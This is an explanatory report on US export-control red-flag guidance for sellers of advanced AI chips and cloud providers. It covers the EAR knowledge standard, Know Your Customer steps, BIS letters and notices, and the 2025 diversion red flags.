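# Government red-flag guidance for AI chip sellers and cloud providers

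## What red-flag guidance is and how it creates legal knowledge

Red-flag guidance is official advice to businesses on which features of a customer or transaction may point to a violation of the law. Banks have long received such guidance on money laundering. US exporters have had a version since the mid-1980s, and in May 2025 the US Commerce Department published a list of red flags for the AI chip trade. Its readers include chip sellers, server makers, data centers and cloud providers.

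Most of the red flags are simple, such as a customer that declines installation or a data center operator that cannot show it has the electricity to run what it is buying. A red flag does not usually forbid a sale, but if a firm notices one and ships anyway, the flag can later serve as evidence of what the firm knew. Under US export law, whether a firm broke the law often depends on what it knew.

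### The chips, the license and the two agencies

The United States has restricted exports of advanced computing chips since October 2022. The stated reason is military. According to BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), China uses such chips to speed up military planning and decisions, to run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and to improve the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons. The government later extended the controls to other destinations, because Chinese buyers were obtaining chips through third countries and using chips in data centers abroad. The first of these is a form of diversion: moving a controlled item to a place, user or use that the US government has not authorized. The latest extension, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It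 reaches data centers anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from countries of concern, meaning the arms-embargoed countries in the regulations' Country Group D:5, which include China, together with Macau. It also requires a license for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. (The rule says "Super Intelligence" where earlier ones said "Artificial Intelligence", following an executive order.)

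The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It decides on license applications, maintains the Entity List of named parties to whom exports need a license, and brings enforcement cases. BIS therefore publishes the warning signs and may later accuse a firm of ignoring them. It does not always draft alone. In its press release on the November rule, BIS (2026) credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

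A license is permission from BIS for a particular export, reexport (a shipment from one foreign country to another) or other regulated activity. A License Exception is a standing permission in the regulations that a firm may use without applying if it meets the conditions. If a sale needs a license and no exception fits, the firm must get the license or drop the sale. BIS reviews applications under a policy that it can change without changing the license requirement. In January 2026, for example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. When a firm applies, officials assess the customer themselves. Red flags matter most when the seller has concluded that it needs no license, because officials never see those sales.

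The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is a bureau of the Treasury Department. Banks must send it confidential suspicious activity reports, and it issues alerts about what they should look for. It has no part in licensing exports, but it is relevant to the chip trade because payments for diverted chips usually pass through a bank.

### Red flags, typologies, advisories and rules

A typology describes how a scheme usually works, which helps investigators understand a case. For example, a newly formed company in a third country might order AI servers, have them delivered to a freight forwarder, and send them on to China under a different description. The seller will rarely see the whole scheme, but it may see one piece, such as a freight forwarder's address in the box for the final destination. That piece is a red flag. A red flag has to be something that a sales clerk or compliance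 officer can notice from the information available to them.

An advisory, also called an alert or guidance, is a document in which an agency publishes typologies, red flags or recommended precautions. It does not by itself create an offense. A binding rule, by contrast, has a legal basis and an effective date, and breaking it is a violation whether or not the firm has read any advisory. Guidance can also appear inside the regulations themselves. BIS's general list of red flags, for example, is in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, under the heading "Know Your Customer" guidance.

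### The knowledge standard

Many duties in the EAR begin only when a firm has "knowledge" of some fact. But some apply regardless, such as the license requirement for exporting certain chips to China, which holds whatever the exporter believed about the paperwork.

General Prohibition Ten, the broadest knowledge-based rule, forbids anyone to proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. BIS explains that it also covers related shipping, financing and other services, applies to every item subject to the EAR, and allows no License Exception. The "catch-all" controls in Part 744 of the EAR depend on what a customer will do with an item. BIS warned in 2025 that, under these controls, a sale to a cloud provider may need a license if the seller has knowledge that the provider will train an AI model for a party from a country of concern and that the model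 will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

The November 2026 rule also depends on the exporter's knowledge. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, an exporter needs a license if, at the time of the transaction, it has knowledge that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance to companies from countries of concern. Total processing performance is the EAR's measure of computing power, calculated as operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Whether the exporter "knew" that the data center would exceed this exact threshold is less clear-cut.

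Part 772 of the EAR defines knowledge to include both "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur" and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Under the definition, such awareness may be inferred from "conscious disregard of facts known to a person" or "willful avoidance of facts".

A seller can therefore have knowledge in the legal sense without being certain. A seller who thinks a buyer will very probably send the servers on to China, and takes the order, has knowledge even if the buyer never admitted the plan. A seller who suspected as much and deliberately avoided finding out may have it too. The test is meant to cover willful blindness, as NYU's compliance and enforcement blog points out, and in practice the question is "What did you really think was happening?" The test's wording has been in the EAR since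 1996. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the main US anti-bribery law, has used the same test since 1988, chiefly against companies that paid bribes through agents and did not ask where the money went.

The definition is awkward in two ways. First, it treats "reason to know" as just another way of saying "knowledge". In ordinary speech the phrase suggests what a sensible person would have worked out, but the definition then refers to awareness, which is a state of mind. Second, as Export Law Blog observed when writing about a BIS case against the firm Amplifier Research, neither the definition nor the section on violations explains when a company, as opposed to one of its employees, knows something. That is a practical problem for a chip seller with a sales team in one country and a compliance office in another.

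### The Know Your Customer steps

The guidance in Supplement No. 3 tells firms how to behave under this standard. BIS sets out six steps.

1. Decide whether there are red flags. The firm takes account of anything abnormal that suggests a wrong use, user or destination. One of the examples is an order for equipment built for 120 volts when the country runs on 220. The published lists are illustrations, so an odd fact can be a red flag without appearing on any of them.

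2. If there are red flags, inquire. The firm has a duty to check the suspicious circumstances and to ask about the end use, the end user and the final country. It can no longer simply repeat what the customer told it.

3. Do not self-blind. Self-blinding means deliberately avoiding information that would reveal a problem with a transaction. The guidance gives the example of telling the sales force to discourage customers from discussing where a product will really go. Such a policy does not protect the firm, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case.

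4. Make sure that employees know how to handle red flags. What one employee knows can count as the firm's own knowledge. The firm therefore needs procedures that bring the information to senior people who can evaluate it, and the lack of them may itself look like self-blinding.

5. Reassess everything after the inquiry. If the answers explain the red flag, the sale may go ahead. If they do not and the firm ships anyway, it runs the risk of having had "knowledge".

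6. If concern remains, refrain from the sale, or put all the relevant information before BIS, normally as a license application, and wait.

The fourth step partly answers the question about companies. It states that an employee's knowledge "can be imputed" to the firm, but doesn't specify when it will be.

The guidance doesn't specify how thorough the inquiry in the second step must be. BIS's *Know your customer guidance*, a web version of the same text, describes a duty "to exercise due diligence" and to "ensure" an appropriate end use, while the Supplement mentions only checking and inquiring. Ensuring an appropriate end use requires much more than asking about it, so a careful firm may not know which version to plan for.

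Under the general guidance, a firm that sees no red flag "should be able to proceed" on the information it has received. Unless the EAR expressly requires more, the firm has no affirmative duty to verify what the customer says or investigate further.

Much less of that reassurance remains for sellers of AI chips. BIS's 2025 notice recommends checks on every new customer, including its date of incorporation and its ownership. Some of the notice's red flags consist of missing information, such as when the seller cannot determine where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A seller that never asked can hardly claim that no such flag came up. BIS goes further in the November 2026 rule, where it says that data centers, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters are "required to perform robust due diligence" on their customers as part of complying with the new control. That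 comes close to the "express requirement" for which the older guidance makes an exception, so the no-flag passage alone is probably not enough for a chip seller to rely on.

### Guidance that does not interpret the law

Supplement No. 3 includes the sentence "This guidance does not change or interpret the EAR" near the top. That is hard to reconcile with its warning, a few paragraphs later, that a firm that ships despite an unexplained red flag may have had "knowledge" and so committed a violation.

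They can be partly reconciled. The definition in Part 772 already allows BIS to infer awareness from facts that a firm consciously disregarded, and an ignored red flag is such a fact whether or not it appears on a list. On this view, the list does not change the law but does affect the evidence, because a firm will struggle to argue that it saw nothing odd in a circumstance the government has named as suspicious.

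A red flag alone does not establish knowledge. According to the Supplement, red flags are circumstances that should cause "reasonable suspicion". Knowledge requires awareness of a high probability. A customer's short business history may justify some questions, but it does not by itself make diversion highly probable. How far the case moves from suspicion toward knowledge depends on whether the firm asks questions, what answers it gets, and whether it ships without a believable one.

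Some newer entries fit the disclaimer badly. One concerns a chip factory connected, by a bridge or a tunnel for instance, to another building where advanced chips are made. Unless a BIS advisory opinion resolves the flag, the two buildings count as a single "facility" under a section of the EAR. It is difficult to see what that is if not an interpretation. Another entry says that an exporter who knows that a foreign party has owners on the Entity List has "an affirmative duty" to work out their percentage of ownership. (BIS suspended that paragraph in November 2025, with the stay set to run until November 9, 2026.)

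Trade lawyers tend to treat the guidance as something to obey. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* states that exporters "must" follow it. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* says that ignoring a red flag could be enough for BIS to bring an enforcement action. BIS officials have encouraged this reading. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way Law Firms Say* (2025) relays the law firm WilmerHale's report that a BIS official told an industry panel to expect heavier penalties where red flags were present or due diligence was inadequate. This account is second-hand, but it agrees with what the Supplement says about self-blinding.

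BIS tried to settle the matter in its *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004). It proposed that a firm would have knowledge if a reasonable person in its situation would conclude that the fact in question was "more likely than not". It also proposed deleting the sentence about not changing or interpreting the EAR, because the red flags would gain a formal legal role. In return, a safe harbor would protect a firm from enforcement over a red flag it had found if the firm resolved the flag and reported everything to BIS before shipping, and BIS agreed or said that it would not respond. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days.

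BIS maintained that "more likely than not" changed nothing in practice, since careful companies already turned down such deals. The proposal drew 18 comments, nine of them from associations, and the most common opinion was that BIS was in fact changing the substance of the definition. Commenters also called the safe harbor long and complicated, and some said that applying for a license would be simpler and probably faster. BIS withdrew the whole package in *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2006) because it had concluded that the package would neither clarify the public's responsibilities nor make the regulations more effective.

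The older definition, which depends on awareness, therefore still applies. It is arguably more favorable to firms than the reasonable-person test, but they did not get the protection that would have come with the change. If a firm honestly investigates a red flag and decides to ship, it has its own records as evidence, but BIS has not promised that those records will be enough.

### The same sale with two different files

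In a hypothetical case, a US distributor receives an order for 40 servers with controlled AI chips from a new customer, a software company in Portugal. The chips need no license for Portugal as long as neither the customer nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in a country of concern. Months after delivery, the servers are found in China.

In the first version, the distributor's file contains the customer's business license, the data center's address, a statement of ownership and a signed promise not to reexport. The documents are consistent, and the customer accepted installation at that address. Whoever sent the servers to China without a license broke the law, but little in the file suggests that the distributor was aware of a high probability that this would happen. The distributor relied on the customer's statements and had no cause to doubt them. BIS may still investigate and ask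 whether the distributor made the checks recommended in 2025.

In the second version, the file has one more email. A week before shipment, the customer tells a salesperson that it no longer wants installation and that the servers' final address should be a freight forwarder's warehouse. Supplement No. 3 lists both declining installation and naming a freight forwarder as the final destination as red flags. The salesperson changes the address without telling anyone, and the servers ship.

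The goods, the buyer and the outcome are the same, but BIS now has a fact that the distributor knew and disregarded. It can attribute the salesperson's knowledge to the company and cite the published list to show why the email should have prompted a question. BIS would still have to show awareness of a high probability, and the distributor could argue that customers often use their own installers. That argument would be far stronger if the distributor had asked at the time and kept the installer's contract and a credible explanation for the warehouse. If a manager had told the salesperson not to ask, the company would also face a charge of self-blinding.

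The example also shows that a list leaves open who judges the signs, how specific they are, and how current they are. BIS would have made the decision on a license application, but here a salesperson made it without realizing there was one to make. A clerk can check "freight forwarder as final destination" against an order form, but "little or no business background" could describe any start-up, and commenters were already complaining in the 2004 round that BIS had not explained when a given flag applied. The people who divert chips can also read the lists, and they can easily replace a forwarder's address with a less suspicious one.

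## What each kind of government notice leaves the firm to judge

BIS makes the decision when a seller applies for a license, while a seller working from a list of red flags has to decide alone. Several kinds of notice fall between the two because officials have already made part of the judgment. For instance, BIS may have named a suspect customer, declared a whole class of chips suspect, or told one company that it now needs a license for a product it could previously sell without one.

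BIS (2024) describes most of these notices and what each one obliges a firm to do. BIS issued that guidance in July 2024, when its main concern was the diversion of electronics to Russia. The table below adds the notices of May 2025 and is ordered roughly by how much of the judgment the government makes, from most to least.

| Notice | Who picks the criteria | Who gathers the facts | Who weighs them | Who pays for an error |
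|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry | The government, in the EAR | The government; the firm only matches names and addresses | A committee of several departments | The listed party and its suppliers if the listing is wrong; the seller if it misses a match |
| "Is informed" letter | BIS | BIS | BIS, when it sends the letter and again on each application | The recipient, in lost sales |
| Red-flag letter or Project Guardian request | BIS | BIS supplies the suspicion; the firm looks for an explanation | The firm, starting from BIS's warning of a high probability | The firm, more heavily if it ships against the warning; the customer if the suspicion is wrong |
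| Supplier list | BIS | BIS supplies names from trade data; the firm looks for red flags | The firm | The firm; any innocent company on the list |
| Notice on Huawei chips | BIS | BIS, on how Chinese firms make the chips; the user, on whether a license exists | BIS sets a presumption, which the user can try to rebut | Users and sellers of the chips |
| Policy statement on AI training | BIS | The firm | The firm | The firm; foreign firms also risk an Entity List entry |
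| General red-flag list | BIS, though the firm must watch for other signs too | The firm | The firm, with BIS possibly reviewing the decision later | The firm; lawful customers it turns away |

Private companies bear most of the direct cost in every row. If BIS draws a restriction too broadly, sellers and their customers lose lawful trade. A firm that trusts the wrong customer may face an enforcement case, and one that trusts too few customers loses sales. BIS bears none of these costs, though the public is harmed if the chips reach a weapons program.

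### Entity List entries and "is informed" letters

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the Entity List. Under section 744.11 of the EAR, they need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The published entry specifies which items need a license for that party and how BIS will treat applications. The seller has to compare the names and addresses in an order with the list, which is clerical work unless there is a near match. A customer that only shares an address with a listed company is not itself listed, but the shared address is a red flag that the seller has to assess.

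An "is informed" letter works faster and usually in private. BIS writes to tell one company that certain exports now need a license. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, a law firm's bulletin, a BIS official sends such a letter citing an unacceptable risk of diversion or other conduct against US interests, and BIS has been using these letters more often. Each letter specifies the items or activities it covers, how to apply for a license and how BIS will review applications. The company does not have to decide whether the customer is trustworthy, but it breaks the law if it goes ahead without a license, as it would with any other license requirement.

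Nvidia's experience in April 2025 shows how much such an instruction can cost. The government told the company on April 9 that it needed a license to export its H20 chip to China, and on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. The government's stated reason was the risk that someone would use the chip in a Chinese supercomputer or divert it to one, according to Nvidia's filing, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion that quarter. Better customer screening would not have avoided it, because the restriction applied to the chip and the country. AMD, whose MI308 chip came under the same restriction,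 also reported a charge. Miller & Chevalier thought BIS had probably used "is informed" letters.

A more recent letter concerned AI models instead of chips. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a license before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In response, Anthropic withdrew the models from all users. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that later in June, after an assessment of "diversion risks", Lutnick lifted the requirement on Mythos for a list of approved organizations. Less than three weeks after the letter, he withdrew the controls entirely. In a statement quoted in Fox Business'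 *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models.

BIS issued the June letter quickly, with less review than an Entity List entry, which several departments must vote on. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The letter also left open whether an AI provider "exports" anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply, a question raised in an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, described the action as a significant new application of export control powers. So even a company with no customer to assess may need lawyers to work out what the government has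 restricted.

### Letters that name a suspect

In a red-flag letter, BIS tells a company that one of its customers may have illegally passed on items of the same type the company previously sold it. The company still decides whether to make the next sale, but BIS expects it to do more checks first. In a Project Guardian request, BIS asks a company to watch for a particular party, or for inquiries about a particular item. If an order comes in, BIS wants the company to refuse it, or at least suspend it, and contact the local enforcement office.

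Both carry more legal weight than an entry on a published list. Supplement No. 3 treats an ordinary red flag as a reason for suspicion, which falls short of knowledge. But BIS's 2024 table describes the agency's own notification of a red flag as "knowledge of high probability that a violation may occur", wording close to the EAR's definition of knowledge. A letter therefore gives the firm the knowledge that BIS would otherwise have to prove it had.

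A firm that receives a red-flag letter about a customer can still sell to that customer. Suppose a server maker has sold 40 AI servers to a customer, receives a red-flag letter about that customer, and then gets an order for 40 more. According to BIS, the server maker should find "affirmative information" that the customer has stopped making illegal transfers. It should also keep records of what it received, how it verified the information and why it decided to ship. BIS does not specify what information would suffice. A signed promise from the customer is unlikely to be enough, since the customer presumably signed one the first time. An inspection that finds the original 40 servers running at the declared address would be much better evidence.

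BIS treats shipping despite such a warning as an aggravating factor in any later case. A company that voluntarily gives BIS information in response to a Project Guardian request earns mitigation, even in a case about unrelated conduct. Mitigation reduces the penalty but does not give the company immunity.

A supplier list is weaker than a red-flag letter because it does not itself amount to notice of a high probability of diversion. In March 2024, BIS began sending companies lists of foreign parties that, according to commercial trade data, had been diverting sensitive goods to Russia. A recipient may never have dealt with any of them. WilmerHale's *BIS Sets Higher KYC Standards for Companies and Universities* (2024) explains that the recipient should "closely scrutinize" any order from a listed party for red flags.

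BIS has also recommended a list that it does not control. The Trade Integrity Project, run by the Open-Source Centre, a private organization based in the UK, publishes the names of companies in third countries that have shipped certain high-priority goods to Russia since 2023. BIS "strongly encourages" exporters of those goods to screen customers against the list. The names come from trade records, and the seller has to find out what a match means. A company's past shipments to Russia are a good reason to ask questions, but they do not establish that it broke US law or that its next order will also end up in Russia.

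Trade records are also less useful for AI chips than for the parts BIS had in mind. If a data center in Malaysia rents its servers to a Chinese company over the internet, no goods cross a border after the first delivery, so a list compiled from customs data would miss that customer.

### The notice on Huawei's chips

On May 13, 2025, the day it published the red-flag list for AI chips, BIS also issued *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), a notice about advanced chips designed by Chinese companies. The notice treats the chips themselves as suspect, and its warning applies to anyone who uses them.

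BIS believes that advanced Chinese chips are likely to depend on US technology, either because their designers used US software or because the factories used equipment derived from US technology. US rules can therefore apply to the chips even if they never pass through the United States. A Chinese designer would probably have needed a license to send its design files to the factory, and the factory would probably have needed one to send back the finished chips. The involvement of certain companies on the Entity List could also have triggered a license requirement. If nobody obtained the licenses, making the chips likely involved a violation. General Prohibition Ten then applies to anyone who knows of the violation and deals in the chips or uses them.

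BIS named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as presumptively covered. The list is illustrative, so other chips with comparable performance from companies based in countries of concern can also be presumed covered.

Before using such a chip, a firm should confirm with its supplier that BIS authorized both the transfer of production technology from the designer to the factory and the transfer of the finished chip from the factory. This is a narrow factual question, but the firm is unlikely to get a helpful answer. The supplier may be a distributor that never saw the design agreements, and a company already under US restrictions is unlikely to have the right papers. BIS promises not to pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely for technical analysis, such as destructive testing.

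Hughes Hubbard (2025), a law firm, called this the first guidance of its kind on General Prohibition Ten. It advised data centers that they would need to stop using the chips until the supplier confirmed that authorization existed or someone obtained it. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* went further and said the guidance amounts to a prohibition. Morrison Foerster wrote that the notice "confers BIS's own knowledge onto industry". Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, similarly described it as notifying all persons and companies in the United States and abroad.

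BIS chose its words to support that reading. It says there is a "high probability" that the chips required a license, which matches the knowledge standard. But the definition depends on awareness, and publishing a notice does not make everyone aware of it. A small foreign company that had never heard of the notice could argue that it knew nothing about the chips' origin, though a multinational cloud provider with export lawyers could hardly do so. For that provider, the notice leaves less to judge than a supplier list does, even though BIS has named no customer and formally imposed no new license requirement.

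### Training AI models for companies from countries of concern

The third document of that day, BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), deals with firms that help Chinese companies train AI models. It covers three activities. The first is exporting chips to a cloud provider that will train models for a company from a country of concern. The second is an in-country transfer, which BIS defines as a change in end use or end user. A data center that already owns the chips could therefore need a license when it takes on a new customer, even if the chips stay where they are. The third is support by a "US person", which can include providing a service or working under a contract.

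None of the activities in the policy statement automatically requires a license. The controls apply when a seller or cloud provider has knowledge that the AI model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The law firm Morrison Foerster divides this judgment into two steps. The seller or provider first determines whether it would be helping to train a model for a company from a country of concern. If so, it has a red flag, and it must then decide whether, given that red flag, it has knowledge of a military or weapons use.

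The first step mostly involves checking ownership records and contracts. The next is much harder because a cloud provider may be able to see that a Chinese customer is using thousands of chips at once, but cannot tell from this what the customer will do with the finished model. The same language model might write advertising copy and sort intercepted messages, and the customer may not know every future use either.

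WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) states that the three May documents confer "knowledge" on exporters. This is convincing for the Huawei notice but less so for the policy statement on AI training. BIS asserts a high probability that a license was necessary for Huawei's chips. For AI training, it asserts only that access to advanced chips "has the potential" to enable military uses. A potential military use is a good reason to investigate, but most computing equipment has one, and the EAR's definition of knowledge requires more. BIS has therefore told firms what to investigate but left them the difficult judgment of whether their findings amount to knowledge.

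The November 2026 rule removes some of this burden. An exporter that supplies companies from countries of concern with computing power above the rule's threshold needs a license, whether or not it knows of any military purpose. BIS considers each application case by case. The firm has to determine who the customers are and how much computing power they receive, both of which it can investigate. It also has to recognize an exempt "commercial recommender system", such as the software an online store uses to suggest products. The older question about military use still matters below the threshold.

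#### Listing without a violation

The policy statement also warns foreign firms that BIS may add them to the Entity List for acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". It gives the example of training AI models for companies from countries of concern when those models could support weapons or military intelligence.

Even before the warning, the government could list a company whose conduct was lawful, because the Entity List standard depends on US interests and not on proof of an offense. But the warning changes what a foreign cloud provider has to consider. The provider might conclude, correctly, that it lacks knowledge of any military use and needs no license. Officials could still decide that the model "could support" such a use and add the provider to the Entity List, cutting it off from the chips it needs to stay in business.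 Careful records would help the provider in an enforcement case but might not prevent a listing.

A foreign provider that depends on US chips may turn away all Chinese AI developers, including those it could lawfully serve, because it cannot predict which ones officials will object to.

In the November 2026 rule, BIS said it would also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider import restrictions and new license requirements for them. Foreign persons involved in evasion could face Entity List entries and temporary export prohibitions. Data centers that already supply large amounts of computing power to companies from countries of concern have 90 days to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable, so a data center may be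 under pressure to seek a license for a service it believed was lawful when it began.

### Joint compliance notes and other governments' lists

Commerce, Treasury and Justice have also published joint guidance, called tri-seal compliance notes. A March 2023 note covered intermediaries that help Russia evade sanctions and export controls. Its red flags include a customer who will not complete an end-user form, an internet address that does not match the customer's stated location, and a last-minute change to shipping instructions. A July 2023 note explained how companies could report their own violations to each department, and a March 2024 note explained how US sanctions and export controls can apply to people and companies abroad.

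These notes leave the firm with about as much to judge as the general red-flag list does. They name no customer whose orders a firm must refuse, and they were not specific to AI chips. They are useful because they combine the concerns of agencies with different powers. The March 2023 note, for example, lists strange payments alongside strange delivery addresses. A chip seller might otherwise leave the first to its bank and the second to its export office, so it has good reason to have the two talk to each other.

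Other governments' guidance has followed a similar pattern, with Russia as the main concern. The G7's industry guidance of September 2024, the European Commission's due diligence guidance of December 2023 and a British National Crime Agency alert from the same month all describe signs of sanctions evasion, but do not treat AI chips as a separate category. Singapore's customs agency has general warning signs for exporters of strategic goods. The closest shared list is the Common High Priority List, which BIS developed with the EU, Japan and the UK, and it covers goods rather than behavior. In July 2024 it contained 50 six-digit customs codes for goods Russia wanted for its weapons. One code covers "processors and controllers", which can include AI chips as well as much more ordinary ones, so a seller cannot use it to tell which processors would interest a Chinese AI developer.

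### The argument over who should judge

Exporters have long asked for more certainty, but commenters on BIS's 2004 proposal thought its safe harbor was too complicated to be worth using. In January 2025, BIS tried a more specific approach for companies that manufacture and package chips, issuing *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) in response to public requests for additional procedures.

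Under these rules, a manufacturer must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled and meant for data centers. It needs further evidence if the chip's designer is not "approved" or "authorized". The set of approved and authorized designers is close to the list of named parties that many compliance officers would like, but it names acceptable companies instead of suspicious ones. A manufacturer can check a designer's status much more easily than it can judge whether the designer seems trustworthy.

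BIS had given manufacturers a clearer procedure, but in November 2026 it took back some of the decisions that the procedure had let them make. It reduced the ways of overcoming the presumption for designers in places that already face a license requirement for advanced chips. BIS said the change would give the government "critical oversight" of companies trying to use chip factories in third countries.

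Law firms describe the burden on sellers more bluntly than BIS does. Hughes Hubbard refers to "inherently subjective judgments" about how much diligence to conduct on customers, distributors and cloud providers. The description is fair, though the firm was advertising its help with those judgments and so had a reason to stress the difficulty. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* predicts that BIS will expect heightened diligence from everyone in the supply chain, and that failing to do it may increase penalties. A chip maker, a server assembler and a distributor could therefore investigate the same data center separately and reach different conclusions.

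BIS's position is that a company knows its own business. In the 2025 red-flag list, BIS told firms that its suggested certifications were not meant to replace what they had "already determined best mitigates diversion risk". A good argument for this is that the seller talks to the customer's engineers, knows what a normal order looks like and can ask to visit the site. BIS sees none of that unless someone applies for a license or the agency opens an investigation. If BIS published only the names of known diverters, a new shell company would pass every check.

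The argument is weaker when the relevant facts are in government files. A distributor cannot subpoena bank records or read intelligence reports, and it may have no way to discover that three seemingly unrelated customers have the same owner. BIS has said that it shares such information with companies "when possible", so it may sometimes withhold what it knows. It may have good reason to, since a warning could expose a source or alert the suspect. The seller's closeness to the customer is not much help in those cases.

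A sensible division of work would give sellers and officials the questions each can answer. Sellers are well placed to check whether a data center exists and has enough electricity, and whether its operator wants the servers installed there. Officials are better placed to identify hidden ownership networks and to decide which foreign AI projects threaten national security. By that standard, red-flag letters are a good compromise, because BIS supplies a fact the seller could not have found and the seller investigates the order. The policy statement on AI training is a poor one, because it leaves a seller to predict the military use of a model that may not exist yet.

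The November 2026 rule moves partway toward this division. Officials will now review more of the difficult sales, including most of those to Malaysia and Singapore, through license applications. But BIS also expects companies to gather more information about direct and indirect ownership before deciding whether they need to apply. A firm that searches carefully but misses a hidden Chinese owner still has no promise of protection. In the three May 2025 documents, BIS gave such a promise only to people who obtain a Chinese chip solely to test it.

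## Checking a chip sale against the 2025 diversion list

The guidance BIS published for AI chip sellers on May 13, 2025 is five pages long and contains eleven red flags, seven due diligence actions and a list of information worth collecting from customers. It covers advanced chips and anything that contains them, so it applies to server makers as much as to chip companies. Because the red flags add to the general ones in Supplement No. 3, a seller has to use both lists.

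Much of the concern at the time was about Southeast Asia. A month earlier, Singapore had warned companies not to use the city-state to evade other countries' chip controls, according to WorldECR's *US issues guidance on advanced chip diversion amid crackdown on third-country shipments* (2025). Singapore had also charged three men with fraud, amid suspicions that controlled NVIDIA chips had gone on to Malaysia.

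### The eleven red flags

Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from BIS Announcements and Guidance* notes that chip makers and distributors will recognize several of the red flags from earlier guidance on Russia and Iran. These include a missing online presence, addresses typical of shell companies, and premises shared with a listed party. BIS wrote others specifically for AI chips, such as red flags about purchase history and the data center's equipment.

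The two purchase-history flags look at purchases before and after October 2022, when the chip controls began. One applies to any customer that had never received controlled AI chips before then. The other applies to a customer that had received some but whose purchases have increased significantly since. The reason is presumably that a customer that starts buying chips, or buys many more, after the controls began may be buying for someone who can no longer buy directly. A seller can look up its own sales to a customer, but it has to ask about purchases from other sellers.

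Several red flags concern addresses and online presence. A customer may give only a home address as the place where it will use the chips. BIS counts this only if the quantity is too large for personal use, so a researcher buying one chip for a home office would not raise the flag. The reported end user may have no premises of its own, only the address of a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company. The final delivery or installation address may be unknown. The company may also have almost no presence online, or the English version of its website may differ suspiciously from the version in another language.

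The BIS entry on unknown delivery addresses also covers something more important, the location of the customer's or its ultimate parent's headquarters. The flag applies if the seller cannot find out where the headquarters is, or if the customer refuses to answer or answers incompletely. The location can determine whether the sale needs a license. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that the most advanced chips need a license for any destination outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a country of concern. A seller therefore needs a license to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Manila, even if it could supply a Philippine company there without one.

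Sellers had reason to be unsure about this requirement. BIS created it in November 2023 and moved it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, in January 2025. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new parts of that scheme. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) explains that companies did not know whether the older requirement had been suspended too, though it had not been.

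The list of countries also changes. BIS (2026) removed Cambodia from Country Group D:5 on February 3, 2026, so a Cambodian parent company would have mattered for this check in January but not in March.

Another red flag applies when the purchaser's own address is in a country for which the chips already need a license. It is more a reminder to confirm that the license exists than a sign of suspicious behavior. BIS identified these countries by their groups in the regulations (D:1, D:4 and D:5, with some exceptions). Malaysia and Singapore are in none of those groups, but most sales to them have needed a license since November 2026, so a seller should look up the current requirement rather than rely on the groups named in the flag.

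The consignee flag concerns the party that will receive the shipment. BIS's examples are financial institutions, mail centers, freight forwarders, logistics companies and retailers that do not sell electronics, none of which normally needs a large number of AI servers. None of the eleven flags describes a shipping route, although WorldECR reported that the guidance also focuses on suspicious routes. The general list in Supplement No. 3 does have a flag for abnormal routes, which is one reason to keep using it.

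A customer's address is also a red flag if it matches or resembles that of a party on the Consolidated Screening List. That list combines several government lists, including the Entity List, the Treasury's list of sanctioned parties and the State Department's list of parties barred from the arms trade.

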